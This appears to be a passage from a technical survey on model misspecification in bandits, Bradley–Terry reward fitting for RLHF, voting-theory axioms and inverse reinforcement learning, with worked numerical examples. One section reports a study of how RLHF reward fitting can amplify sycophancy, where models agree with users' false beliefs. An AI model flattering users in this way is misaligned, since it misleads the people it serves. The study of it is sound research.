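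A diffuse prior can't help if the truth is outside the model altogether. Suppose two actions succeed with the following probabilities.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| First hypothesis | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Second hypothesis | 0.5 | 0.8 |

When the learner believes the first hypothesis, it takes A, whose results fit the second hypothesis better. When it believes the second, it takes B, whose results fit the first better. Each trial of A moves the log-odds by 0.36 on average towards the second hypothesis, and each trial of B moves them by 0.64 towards the first. These shifts balance only if the learner takes B in 36% of rounds, so it loses an average of 0.07 per round forever. Each hypothesis clearly ranks one action above the other, but the data never permanently favour either hypothesis. Little is known about more general cases. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model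 Misspecification* (2026) describes Thompson sampling's behaviour under misspecification as poorly understood, and begins its analysis with two actions.

### An agent smaller than its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why even a very large prior won't contain a true hypothesis when the agent is part of the world it is learning about. An exact model of that world would have to represent every detail of the agent, including the model itself. The agent is smaller than its world, so it can't store even one fully accurate hypothesis.

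Self-reference makes misspecification worse. In one example, someone tries to map the final route of a road, but the builders read each map and choose a route that contradicts it. A prior over maps therefore cannot include a correct one. The same problem arises in games where players predict each other.

Even when no hypothesis is true, a Bayesian learner's total log-loss exceeds that of any hypothesis h in the prior by at most log(1/π(h)), where π(h) is the prior probability of h. If that probability is one in a million, the bound is 13.8, however long the run. The bound holds because the learner's prediction is a weighted average that includes h's prediction. But it covers only prediction. Demski and Garrabrant note that without realizability, the posterior can oscillate forever, as in the example with two actions, and probabilities can be miscalibrated. Estimates of means, hidden variables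 and causal structure can also be wrong.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, illustrates the gap between prediction and action. Its prior covers all computable environments. It predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, whether or not the world is computable, but the known results about the quality of its actions all assume realizability. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so it is far larger than any environment in its prior.

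Demski and Garrabrant concede that a small agent might know the exact laws and starting conditions of its world, since these could have a short description. But to update on an observation, a Bayesian needs to know the observation's probability under each hypothesis, and the agent couldn't compute those probabilities.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

A statement about one part of the world can be exactly true even if the agent can't model the rest. In the drug example, "1% of patients have a serious reaction" is true, and the second hypothesis fails only because it adds a false headache rate. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) builds a theory on partial hypotheses like this. Each hypothesis assigns every action a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution lies in the chosen action's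 set in every round. Within that set, the distribution can change arbitrarily over time and depend on everything the learner has done.

Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a stable average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema is hard to predict and may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. A hypothesis therefore specifies the expected total but not the split.

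The value of an action under a hypothesis is its lowest expected reward over the credal set, and the benchmark is the highest such value, called the maximin value. For a true hypothesis H,

Reg = T · max_a min_{P in H(a)} E_P[reward] − the learner's expected total reward,

taken for the worst behaviour that H allows.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, applies optimism to this benchmark. It keeps the hypotheses that are consistent with the average outcomes so far, finds the one with the highest maximin value, and repeats the best action under that hypothesis. If the average reward reaches that value, there is no regret, because the true hypothesis is still among those kept and its value is no higher. If the reward falls short, the outcomes lie outside the credal set, and the algorithm can narrow its list. The regret is of order

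R · Z² · W^(5/6) · √T / q,

up to logarithms and a term that hardly depends on T. Here Z is the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis, and W is the number of linear conditions it puts on the outcomes. R and q describe the geometry of the credal sets, and q is small when a set only grazes the edge of the space of possible outcomes. The number of actions doesn't appear, and neither does a misspecification term that grows with T.

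This result requires each hypothesis to fix certain expected values exactly, as with the total number of trips. A hypothesis that only sets a minimum for such values can be much harder to learn. Kosoy constructs a family of such hypotheses, with d-dimensional actions, for which regret is at least of order T^((d−3)/(d−1)), or T^0.9 when d = 21.

### A bound for general classes

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to general classes of set-valued hypotheses. Their bound has the form

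Reg ≤ 2T · dec(x) + α + 2Tδ, with x = √(β/T).

The decision-estimation coefficient, dec(x), measures how much regret per round the learner must risk against hypotheses that its actions barely distinguish from its current estimate. β limits the estimate's total squared error, α limits its total overestimation of rewards, and δ is the probability that these limits fail. For a million hypotheses, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, β is about 21 and α is about 5,400. If dec(x) equals x, the whole bound is about 16,600.

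Overestimation needs its own term because a set-valued hypothesis can be true without being informative. Suppose the hypothesis is that an action's mean reward is at least 0.7, and the actual mean is 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 satisfies the hypothesis in every round and is always too high. Appel and Kosoy use an estimator that works like a betting market, with one bettor for each hypothesis and an extra one who bets that rewards will be lower than estimated. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. None of them can keep profiting, which limits both kinds of error.

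They reduce the Z² in Kosoy's bound to Z in the linear case. They also cover episodic reinforcement learning by treating a whole policy as one action.

Appel and Kosoy object to bounds with a misspecification term because these usually need a model that is accurate everywhere, while realistic approximations are often accurate only in particular regions. The objection is weaker against bounds that use the average misspecification level, which counts only contexts that occur. For a fixed list of actions, the misspecified problem can also be restated with set-valued hypotheses. Each function f becomes the hypothesis that every action's mean reward is within ε of its value under f. If some f is that close to the truth, its hypothesis is true, and its maximin value is at most 2ε below the best reward. The hidden-action problem remains just as hard, but its difficulty now appears in dec(x) instead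 of in a factor of √d.

### What the worst-case benchmark gives up

Suppose the traffic lights on both leisure roads are red for 40 seconds and green for 40. Drivers then wait 10 seconds on average, whether they go to the beach or the cinema. If the beach road instead has 20 seconds of red and 60 of green, and the cinema road has the reverse, drivers going to the beach wait 2.5 seconds on average and drivers going to the cinema wait 22.5. Ignoring the crossing traffic, the even setting is better in the worst case. A learner that always uses it has no regret, even if everyone goes to the beach every day and could have waited 2.5 seconds.

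A more precise hypothesis can recover some of this loss. Appel and Kosoy note that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis in the class does about as well as the highest maximin value among the true hypotheses. If the class also contains the hypothesis that 90% of leisure trips go to the beach, and this is true, the learner has to bring the average wait down to about 4.5 seconds. But adding hypotheses to the class can slow learning.

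Comparing the learner with the best action in hindsight would be more demanding, but the resulting regret must grow exponentially with episode length in some robust reinforcement learning problems. The maximin benchmark avoids this growth but still requires at least one true hypothesis in the class, which may describe only a small part of the world. Neither work gives a computationally efficient algorithm for the general problem.

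## What fitting a Bradley–Terry model recovers

With enough comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit approaches the member of the model class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, as the Bayesian doctor with two false hypotheses did. If the class contains the true score, the fit recovers it. Otherwise the result depends on which pairs of responses the annotators saw, and the fitted ranking can contradict the preferences of most or even all annotators.

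### When the true reward is linear in known features

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the case where nothing is misspecified. The true reward is ⟨θ*, φ(x, y)⟩, where φ lists d known features of a prompt and response, and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For a language model, φ could be the output of the network with its last layer removed, so that the developers fit only a new last layer. (For InstructGPT they trained the other layers too.)

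Write z_i for the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i, and Σ for the average of z_i z_iᵀ over n comparisons. If the comparisons cover every direction in feature space, the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√( (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*) ) ≤ C · κ · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ),

where C is a constant and κ is again the largest inverse slope of the link. The left side is the root mean squared error of the fitted score differences over the pairs that annotators compared. With 100 features and a million comparisons, the right side is about 0.1 if rewards lie between −1 and 1, and about 220 if they lie between −5 and 5, leaving out C and the logarithm.

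The bound follows from the slope and the curvature of the loss. The slope at θ* is the average of

( σ(⟨θ*, z_i⟩) − o_i ) z_i,

where o_i is 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise. The argument needs realizability at this point. Because θ* gives the true win probabilities, each bracket has mean zero, so the slope at θ* is only sampling noise of order √(d/n). The loss curves by at least 1/κ times Σ, so its minimum must lie close to a point where the slope is this small. If no θ gives the true win probabilities, the estimate instead approaches a point where the errors on different pairs cancel.

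Zhu and colleagues show that splitting rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, also recovers θ* if the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. In this model, an annotator picks each response as the best with probability proportional to e^r, then repeats the choice among the remaining responses until all are ranked. Fitting the whole ranking at once gives a smaller error when there are enough rankings.

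### Why the greedy policy can fail

A model can fit the compared pairs accurately and still produce a bad policy. Suppose a prompt has three responses, with rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B and C. Annotators compare A with B many times, but C with B only once. C wins that comparison with probability 1/2. If it wins, the likelihood keeps rising with C's score, so the fit gives C the highest score allowed. The greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest fitted reward, picks C and gets 1 less reward than it would with A. Its expected loss is about 0.5, however often annotators compare A with B.

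The error bound still holds in this example because a large error on one of n comparisons hardly changes the average. Zhu and colleagues prove that such failures can persist with four actions, where the greedy policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

Their remedy is pessimism. The learner values each policy π at the lowest average reward that any θ within the error bound would give it:

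Ĵ(π) = ⟨θ̂, g(π)⟩ − w · √( g(π)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ g(π) ), with g(π) = E_x[ φ(x, π(x)) ] − v.

Here w is the right side of the error bound, and v is a reference feature vector, which is needed because comparisons give information only about differences in score. For example, comparing two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0) gives no information about the weight of the first feature. The first response's score is then completely uncertain, though the difference between the two scores can still be estimated. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

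With B as the reference, A's penalty shrinks as 1/√n. C's penalty doesn't shrink, because C appears in only one comparison. That comparison makes up only 1/n of Σ, and its small share cancels the 1/√n in w. C's penalty is larger than any lead it could have, so with enough data the pessimistic learner picks A.

In general, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times

w · √( g(π*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ g(π*) ).

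The second factor measures coverage, which is how much the learner can tell from the comparisons about the responses the best policy would choose. Poor coverage of bad responses doesn't weaken the guarantee. If C were the best response, this factor would be about √n and the bound wouldn't shrink as n grows. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the dependence on d, n and coverage by more than a constant factor. The learner can't compute the penalty directly for neural networks, and Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty in RLHF as a practical substitute.

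Pessimism protects against errors from limited data, but not against a score class that excludes the true reward. The score class described earlier gives length the same weight for every prompt, although people prefer short answers when they ask factual questions and long responses when they ask for stories. If 80% of prompts are factual questions, the fitted model predicts that the shorter response wins 73% of the time on every prompt. As the data grow, the penalty for uncertainty vanishes, and the pessimistic policy chooses the shorter story, losing 2 in reward each time.

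### The loss as a distance between preferences

Dropping the assumption of a true score leaves only the win probabilities. Let p(y, y' | x) be the probability that annotators prefer y to y', and let the comparison distribution D describe how often they see each prompt and pair. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry loss can be written as

loss(r) = constant + E_D[ KL( p(y, y' | x) ‖ σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y') ) ) ],

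where the KL divergence compares two coins with the given chances of heads. To derive this, collect the cases where y won and the cases where y' won. A pair then contributes −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), where q is the model's prediction. This is the entropy of the annotators' answers plus the KL divergence from p to q, and the entropy doesn't depend on r. If y wins 80% of the time and the model predicts 50%, the pair's loss is 0.69, of which 0.50 is entropy and 0.19 is divergence.

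Fitting therefore finds the KL projection of the true preferences onto the class. If some score in the class reproduces every win probability, the minimum divergence is zero and the fit is exact on the pairs that occur in D. Otherwise, the fit gains accuracy on common pairs by allowing larger errors on rare ones.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 16 responses. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no score could represent them, while keeping the same KL projection. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the root mean squared error of the fitted scores relative to the projection fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted win probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 points for the unaltered preferences. The experiment confirms that the fit approaches the projection,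 but the size of the remaining error depends on how the experimenters altered the preferences.

### Which preferences a score can represent

Besides the test that the odds around every cycle multiply to 1, Pukdee and colleagues give a way of generating data that guarantees a score. Suppose that, for each prompt, one process draws the preferred response from a distribution p₊ and another independently draws the rejected response from p₋. The preferences are then exactly Bradley–Terry, with score

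r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ).

Suppose three responses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under p₊ and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 under p₋. A pair has the first response as winner and the third as loser with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the reverse with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The odds are 6.25 to 1, the same ratio that the two scores imply.

Some developers build preference datasets by labelling a strong model's responses as preferred and a weak model's as rejected. The fitted score then measures how much more often the strong model gives a response than the weak model does. A greeting that only the strong model uses would get a high score even if nobody likes it. The Bradley–Terry model is correctly specified here, but its score need not be the reward the developers want.

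Pukdee and colleagues suggest independence between preferred and rejected responses as a diagnostic. They warn that the model may be misspecified when, for example, someone writes each preferred response by editing the rejected one. But dependence alone is weak evidence of misspecification. If annotators compare only two responses, the rejected response determines the preferred one, yet a score can represent any win probability strictly between 0 and 1. This is consistent with the paper's theorem, which shows only that every representable set of preferences matches those of some independent process, not necessarily the one that generated the data.

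### One cycle and several fitted rankings

Suppose response a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each 80% of the time. The odds around the cycle multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Under a Bradley–Terry model they would multiply to 1, so no score represents these preferences.

If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, each response wins half its comparisons. The three scores tie, and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

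If the data include no comparisons of a with c, the fit can match the other two pairs exactly. In that fit, a scores log 4 higher than b, and b scores log 4 higher than c, so a scores log 16 higher than c. The model then predicts that a beats c 94% of the time, but the true rate is 20%. The mistake can't be detected from the data, because the model can represent the preferences on the pairs that occur.

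A few comparisons of a with c don't correct this. If these comparisons make up 10% of the data and the other two pairs 45% each, the fit still predicts that a beats c 80% of the time. The ranking stays a, b, c until comparisons of a with c reach one third of the data, and above that it reverses to c, b, a. The annotators' preferences are the same throughout, so the ranking depends on how often each pair is compared.

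In a well-specified model, leaving out a pair is much less harmful. Pukdee and colleagues measure the effect with a quantity they call connectivity, which is the smallest value of a ratio over any two functions in the class. The numerator is the mean squared gap between the score differences the two functions assign to the compared pairs. The denominator is the variance, over the test responses, of the gap between the two functions' scores. The paper's bound on the squared error of the fitted score differences is inversely proportional to connectivity. With three responses tested equally, never comparing a with c halves connectivity from 3 to 1.5, so the bound doubles. More comparisons of the other two pairs can make up for that, but they can't remove the bias that a cycle causes.

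Connectivity also matters when a true score exists but lies outside the class. The bound then gains a term equal to the squared misspecification error on the compared pairs divided by the connectivity. When connectivity is low, a small error on those pairs can become a large one elsewhere, much as errors in a few measured actions can add up in a linear bandit.

Connectivity also helps explain some results on real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, using features from a Llama model. They tested each model on UltraFeedback comparisons relabelled by another reward model. Accuracy was 82% after training on UltraFeedback itself, 78% on SHP, 75% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 74% on HH-RLHF. SHP ranked second even though its fitted score differences were the smallest, and it had by far the highest connectivity to the test set.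 But PKU-SafeRLHF had the lowest connectivity and still slightly outperformed HH-RLHF. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from other differences between them.

### Annotators who want different things

When annotators disagree, like the three whose majorities formed a cycle, the fitted scores follow average win rates. At the minimum of the loss, its slope with respect to each response's score is zero, so each response's predicted number of wins equals its observed number. If annotators compare all pairs equally often and the scores are unrestricted, responses with higher predicted win rates have higher scores. The fitted ranking is therefore the ranking by average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves this for annotators whose judgements depend on a "hidden context", such as their circumstances,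 that the model isn't given. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also credits Anderson and colleagues (2009) with the result.

A win rate doesn't measure how strongly people prefer an answer. In an example from *Distributional Preference Learning*, a minority of low-income students care a great deal about being told of Pell Grants, US federal grants for students in financial need. Suppose that mentioning the grants raises utility by 10 for the 20% of students who could apply and lowers it by 1 for everyone else. Mentioning them then raises average utility by 1.2. But if each student picks the answer that is better for them, the answer that leaves out the grants wins 80% of the time, and the fitted model gives that answer the higher score.

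With more alternatives, some of this intensity shows up in the comparisons, because a response that someone values highly also beats more of the others. Both expected utility and the Borda count can be written as an average over hidden contexts z,

E_z[ g_z( u(y, z) ) ],

where u(y, z) is the utility of response y in context z. For expected utility, g_z leaves the utility unchanged. For the Borda count, g_z turns it into the share of alternatives with lower utility in that context. If utilities follow a standard normal distribution, raising a response's utility from 0 to 1 increases that share by 34 percentage points, but raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 2. The fit therefore gives too little weight to very good and very bad outcomes.

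### What the fit violates from voting theory

Suppose three of five annotators rank the responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, which makes A the Condorcet winner. But A's average win rate is 60%, while B's is 70%, because B beats C every time. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but the true rate is 40%.

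This violates pairwise majority consistency, one of two axioms that *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) adapts from voting theory. Under this axiom, if some available reward function produces a ranking that a majority agrees with on every pair, the fitted ranking must be that one. Here that ranking is A, B, C.

Adding a response can also change the order of the existing ones. If 70% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 30% rank them B, C, A, then A has the highest win rate, 70% against 65% for B. Adding a near-copy of C gives B another opponent it always beats, which raises B's win rate to 77% while A's stays at 70%. This could easily happen when developers sample responses from a language model, because they get many near-copies. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2025) reweights the Bradley–Terry loss to make the fit robust to such copies.

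The other axiom, Pareto optimality, is weaker. It requires the fitted ranking to place one response above another whenever every annotator does. An unrestricted score satisfies this when every pair is compared equally often, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has a higher win rate. A score fitted within a restricted class may violate the axiom.

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of a response's detail and warmth, and annotators value one extra unit of each as follows.

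| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of annotators | −1 | 3 |
| 40% of annotators | 2 | −1 |

The annotators compare pairs that differ by one unit of detail or by one unit of warmth, in equal numbers. The more detailed response wins 40% of the time and the warmer one wins 60%, so the fitted weights are −0.41 for detail and 0.41 for warmth. Suppose response a has two more units of detail and one more unit of warmth than b. The first group values a above b by 1 and the second by 3, so everyone prefers a. But a's fitted score is 0.41 lower than b's. Even if 1% of the data compared a with b and a won every time, the model would predict that a beats b only 46% of the time.

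Each annotator here has a reward that is linear in the two features, so the class contains everyone's reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies this setting under the name "linear social choice". To guarantee its axioms, it has to replace loss minimisation with a rule adapted from voting theory. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives an implementable algorithm whose rankings violate the two axioms less often than those from a linear Bradley–Terry fit, on synthetic and real preferences. It leaves nonlinear rewards to future work.

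Whether these violations are faults depends on what developers want the score to do. In the example with five annotators, B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of two, so someone looking for a compromise might prefer B. Majority consistency wouldn't help the students who need Pell Grants either, because the majority prefers the answer that doesn't mention the grants. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every preference-learning objective is in effect a voting rule, so no choice of objective is neutral. It also cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model's possible responses form a vast structured space and the model changes as developers collect data.

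### When a bias in the data changes sign in the reward

Misspecification can also make the fitted reward favour one kind of response when a natural measure of annotator bias favours the other. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies models that agree with users' false beliefs. It measures annotator bias as the log-odds that a response agreeing with the user beats one correcting them, averaged over pairs of such responses. If the preferences are exactly Bradley–Terry, this average equals the gap in mean fitted reward between agreeing and correcting responses.

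The counterexample has four responses. Responses a and b agree with the user, and c and d correct the user. The second column of the table shows how often the original model gives each response, which also determines how often annotators see it.

| Response | Share | Beats a | Beats b | Beats c | Beats d | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (agrees) | 10% | – | 49.1% | 41.4% | 12.6% | −0.274 |
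| b (agrees) | 50% | 50.9% | – | 35.6% | 98.0% | 0.024 |
| c (corrects) | 30% | 58.6% | 64.4% | – | 5.6% | 0.145 |
| d (corrects) | 10% | 87.4% | 2.0% | 94.4% | – | −0.281 |

These preferences contain a cycle in which b usually beats d, d beats c, and c beats b. The average log-odds over mixed pairs are 0.316 in favour of agreement, but the mean fitted reward is 0.066 lower for the agreeing responses than for the correcting ones.

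The disagreement comes mostly from b's 98% win rate over d. Its log-odds of 3.9 are enough to make the average positive. But the win rate itself is only 48 percentage points above 50%, and the agreeing responses still win only 48.4% of mixed comparisons overall. The fitted scores are all close to zero, where the link is nearly linear, so the reward gap is about four times the difference between this overall win rate and 50%.

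In this example the error happens to favour the truth. Swapping the labels, so that c and d agree with the user and a and b correct them, makes the error harmful, because the fitted reward then favours agreement even though the log-odds favour correction.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that a large enough bias keeps its sign. Let ε now be the average error of the fitted win probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose all true and fitted probabilities on those pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ. The reward gap is then at least the average log-odds minus

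ε / ( δ(1 − δ) ).

In the counterexample, ε is about 0.17 and δ is 0.02, so the subtracted term is 8.8 and the theorem guarantees nothing useful. If all the probabilities lay between 10% and 90%, average log-odds of 0.316 would guarantee a positive gap only if the error were below 2.8 percentage points. The average error in the simulation by Pukdee and colleagues was still 6.6 points after 131,072 comparisons.

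## How people's comparisons depart from the assumed model

Even annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly will sometimes disagree, because the model gives the weaker response some chance of winning every comparison. Disagreement alone is therefore weak evidence against the model. The pattern of the disagreement matters, and so does how far it shifts the fitted reward.

### What an agreement rate leaves open

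The Bradley–Terry model reproduces the 73% agreement rate of InstructGPT's labelers if every pair of responses has a score gap of 1.65. Each labeler then picks the better response 84% of the time, and two labelers agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. The rate would also be 73% if labelers always agreed on 46% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, or if 84% of labelers held one fixed opinion on every pair and 16% held the opposite one. In this last case, the disagreement comes entirely from differences in taste, since no labeler makes mistakes.

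Pairwise comparisons may not be enough to distinguish differences in taste from noise. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two responses cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. If each annotator judges one pair, every response wins half its comparisons, just as it would if everyone chose at random. A Bradley–Terry model with equal scores fits either case perfectly. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because B never comes first when the annotators are divided but comes first a third of the time when they rank at random. OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT, but a loss that treats each pair separately does not use this information.

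### Cycles within one person

The cycle among three annotators described earlier came from pooling people who were each consistent. Raheja and Pochhi's survey describes another source of cycles, which is that different attributes can dominate different comparisons. Suppose an annotator goes by accuracy when one response is clearly more accurate, and by tone otherwise. Response a has the best tone and the most errors, c has the worst tone and the fewest errors, and b lies in between. If she notices a difference in accuracy only between a and c, she prefers a to b and b to c for their tone, but c to a for its accuracy. Asking more people who judge this way would not remove the cycle.

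A model that predicts each win probability directly can represent cyclic preferences, but accuracy on held-out comparisons is an insensitive test of whether such a model is needed. Suppose each response in a cycle of three beats the next 80% of the time. The direct model picks the winner 80% of the time, while even the best ranking gets one of the three pairs backwards and is right 60% of the time. If 5% of the test pairs belong to such cycles, the direct model is only one percentage point more accurate over the whole test. A Bradley–Terry model could score nearly as well on a benchmark and still get a third of the pairs in those cycles backwards.

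### How a tiny error in the human model can ruin the inference

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward from what they do. It usually assumes Boltzmann rationality, which means the person takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the long-run reward the action leads to and β sets how reliably they choose well. When the person is choosing between two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

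Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a small error in the model of the person leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. They measure the model error by the KL divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and the assumed ones, and the reward error by the squared distance between the fitted parameters and those the correct model would have given on the same data.

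Their first theorem shows that even a tiny departure from the assumed model can cause a large error in the inferred parameters. For any dataset of continuous actions and any ε > 0, some person stays within ε of the model in every situation and for every reward, yet the squared error in that person's inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible.

In their illustration, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, determines whether high or low numbers earn more. Suppose the learner sees a single action, 0.9. Under the assumed model, it infers a θ near 1, which favours high numbers. But suppose a real person whose θ is below 0.001 is a billion times more likely than the model assumes to pick a number in a tiny window around 0.9. The right inference is then that θ is close to 0. If the window is 10⁻¹² wide, the KL divergence is only about 0.013,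 because even such a person picks a number inside it less than once in a thousand tries.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the quirk has to occur exactly where the data are. It also can't carry over directly to comparisons, because two outcomes leave no room for a narrow spike. But with comparisons, a small divergence can still mean a large error in the score gap, because the link is flat at extreme win rates. A true win rate of 99% and an assumed one of 99.9% have a KL divergence of 0.014, but the score gaps they imply differ by 2.3. Near a win rate of 50%, the same divergence changes the gap by only about 0.34.

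### When the error stays in proportion

Their second theorem gives a condition that rules such cases out. It requires the logarithm of each choice probability, for the true person and for the model, to be strongly concave in the reward parameters. In other words, its curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. Then

E[ squared reward error ] ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL( true choices ‖ assumed choices ) ],

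where the right side averages over the situations the person actually meets. The reward error itself is therefore at most proportional to the square root of the divergence, so halving the guaranteed error takes a model four times as close.

For a Bradley–Terry comparison with one unknown score gap, c is the smallest slope of the link function, 1/κ. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a divergence of 0.014 allows a typical error of about 0.5 in the gap. If they lie between −5 and 5, the same divergence bounds the squared error at about 620, which is more than the largest possible squared error, 400.

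Hong and colleagues describe the condition as natural. Under it, an action that has become less popular as a parameter rises can't become more popular again as the parameter rises further. They also give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, and some ordinary models of comparison violate it too. If people answer at random 10% of the time, even a hopeless response wins 5% of its comparisons. The logarithm of its win rate therefore levels off, and the condition fails once the reward gap exceeds about 1.5. With several features, the condition as stated fails for every comparison, because one comparison gives no information about directions in which the two responses don't differ. Averaging the condition over comparisons would amount to requiring that the comparisons together cover every direction.

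The experiments are more encouraging than the theory alone, because small divergences from the assumed model led to only small errors in the inferred reward in all of them. In three small grid worlds, the unknown parameter was the reward for reaching a goal, and simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often they would slip or were short-sighted. In a modified Lunar Lander game, the parameter was the position of the landing pad, and the demonstrators misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning.

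Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred pad position fell as the learner's model of the players moved from near-optimal play towards the imitated policy. This is good evidence that ordinary human mistakes needn't have the same effect as the adversarial quirk. But the learner estimated only one number in each experiment, and its model of the players moved in a straight line towards the correct one, whereas a reward model for language can be wrong in far more ways.

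### Why another measure gives a gloomier answer

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach much more pessimistic conclusions, largely because they ask whether the inferred reward ranks policies correctly. They prove that a learner assuming Boltzmann rationality is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if its model is right except possibly for β. A wrong β multiplies every score by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same. The learner still recovers the best policies if the person takes the best actions most often. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption.

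A model can identify the best action and still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose a person picks A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and their true rewards are 10, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model scores the options by the logarithms of those frequencies, which are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. It correctly puts A first. But it ranks always choosing B (−1.20) above choosing A or C with equal probability (−1.41), even though the second policy has a higher true expected reward, 5 compared with 1.

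In 2022, Skalse and Abate treated two rewards as either equivalent or not, so they did not distinguish small errors from large ones. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead use a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. They object to the distance that Hong and colleagues use because, under that distance, a reward that favours one response by 0.01 is very close to one that disfavours it by 0.01, although optimising them gives opposite results.

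By the new measure, no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward is robust to small perturbations. For comparisons, for example, the predicted win rate is 50.25% at a score gap of 0.01 and 49.75% at a gap of −0.01, so a bias of half a percentage point is enough to make one gap look like the other.

How much this matters depends on why the gap is small. If people are nearly indifferent, choosing the wrong response does almost no harm, even though it is the worst possible error under the distance. But Bradley–Terry scores are relative to the noise in people's answers, so a gap can also be small because annotators can't tell which response is better, as with two long proofs of which only one is correct. In that case, the half-point bias may determine an important choice.

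Skalse and Abate prove that if a learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, the reward it infers can be nearly unrelated to the true one. A discount factor γ makes a reward t steps ahead count γ^t as much as one now. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.94 and the learner assumes 0.95. Let each place s have a number Φ(s), and add 0.95Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. At a discount factor of 0.95, these additions cancel along any route except for a constant, so they don't change the learner's predictions, and the learner can't rule them out from the data. At 0.94 they don't quite cancel. If Φ is 1,000 at a café and 0 elsewhere, each arrival there earns an extra 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, although nothing in the person's behaviour suggests that they like the café. Small errors about where actions lead cause the same problem.

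Hong and colleagues reach their milder conclusion about short-sighted people by assuming bounded rewards and data that determine the parameters uniquely, which rules out choosing a huge Φ. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might remove some of their negative results, but the true reward would then have to satisfy the restriction, which is the realizability assumption again. These two results don't apply to RLHF as a bandit, because the episode ends after one response.

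### Mistakes about what people are judging

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated irrational people and compared a learner that knew the type of irrationality with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption made the inferred reward less accurate by far more than the irrationality itself did. In one grid, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a more distant one is beyond that range. The Boltzmann learner concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

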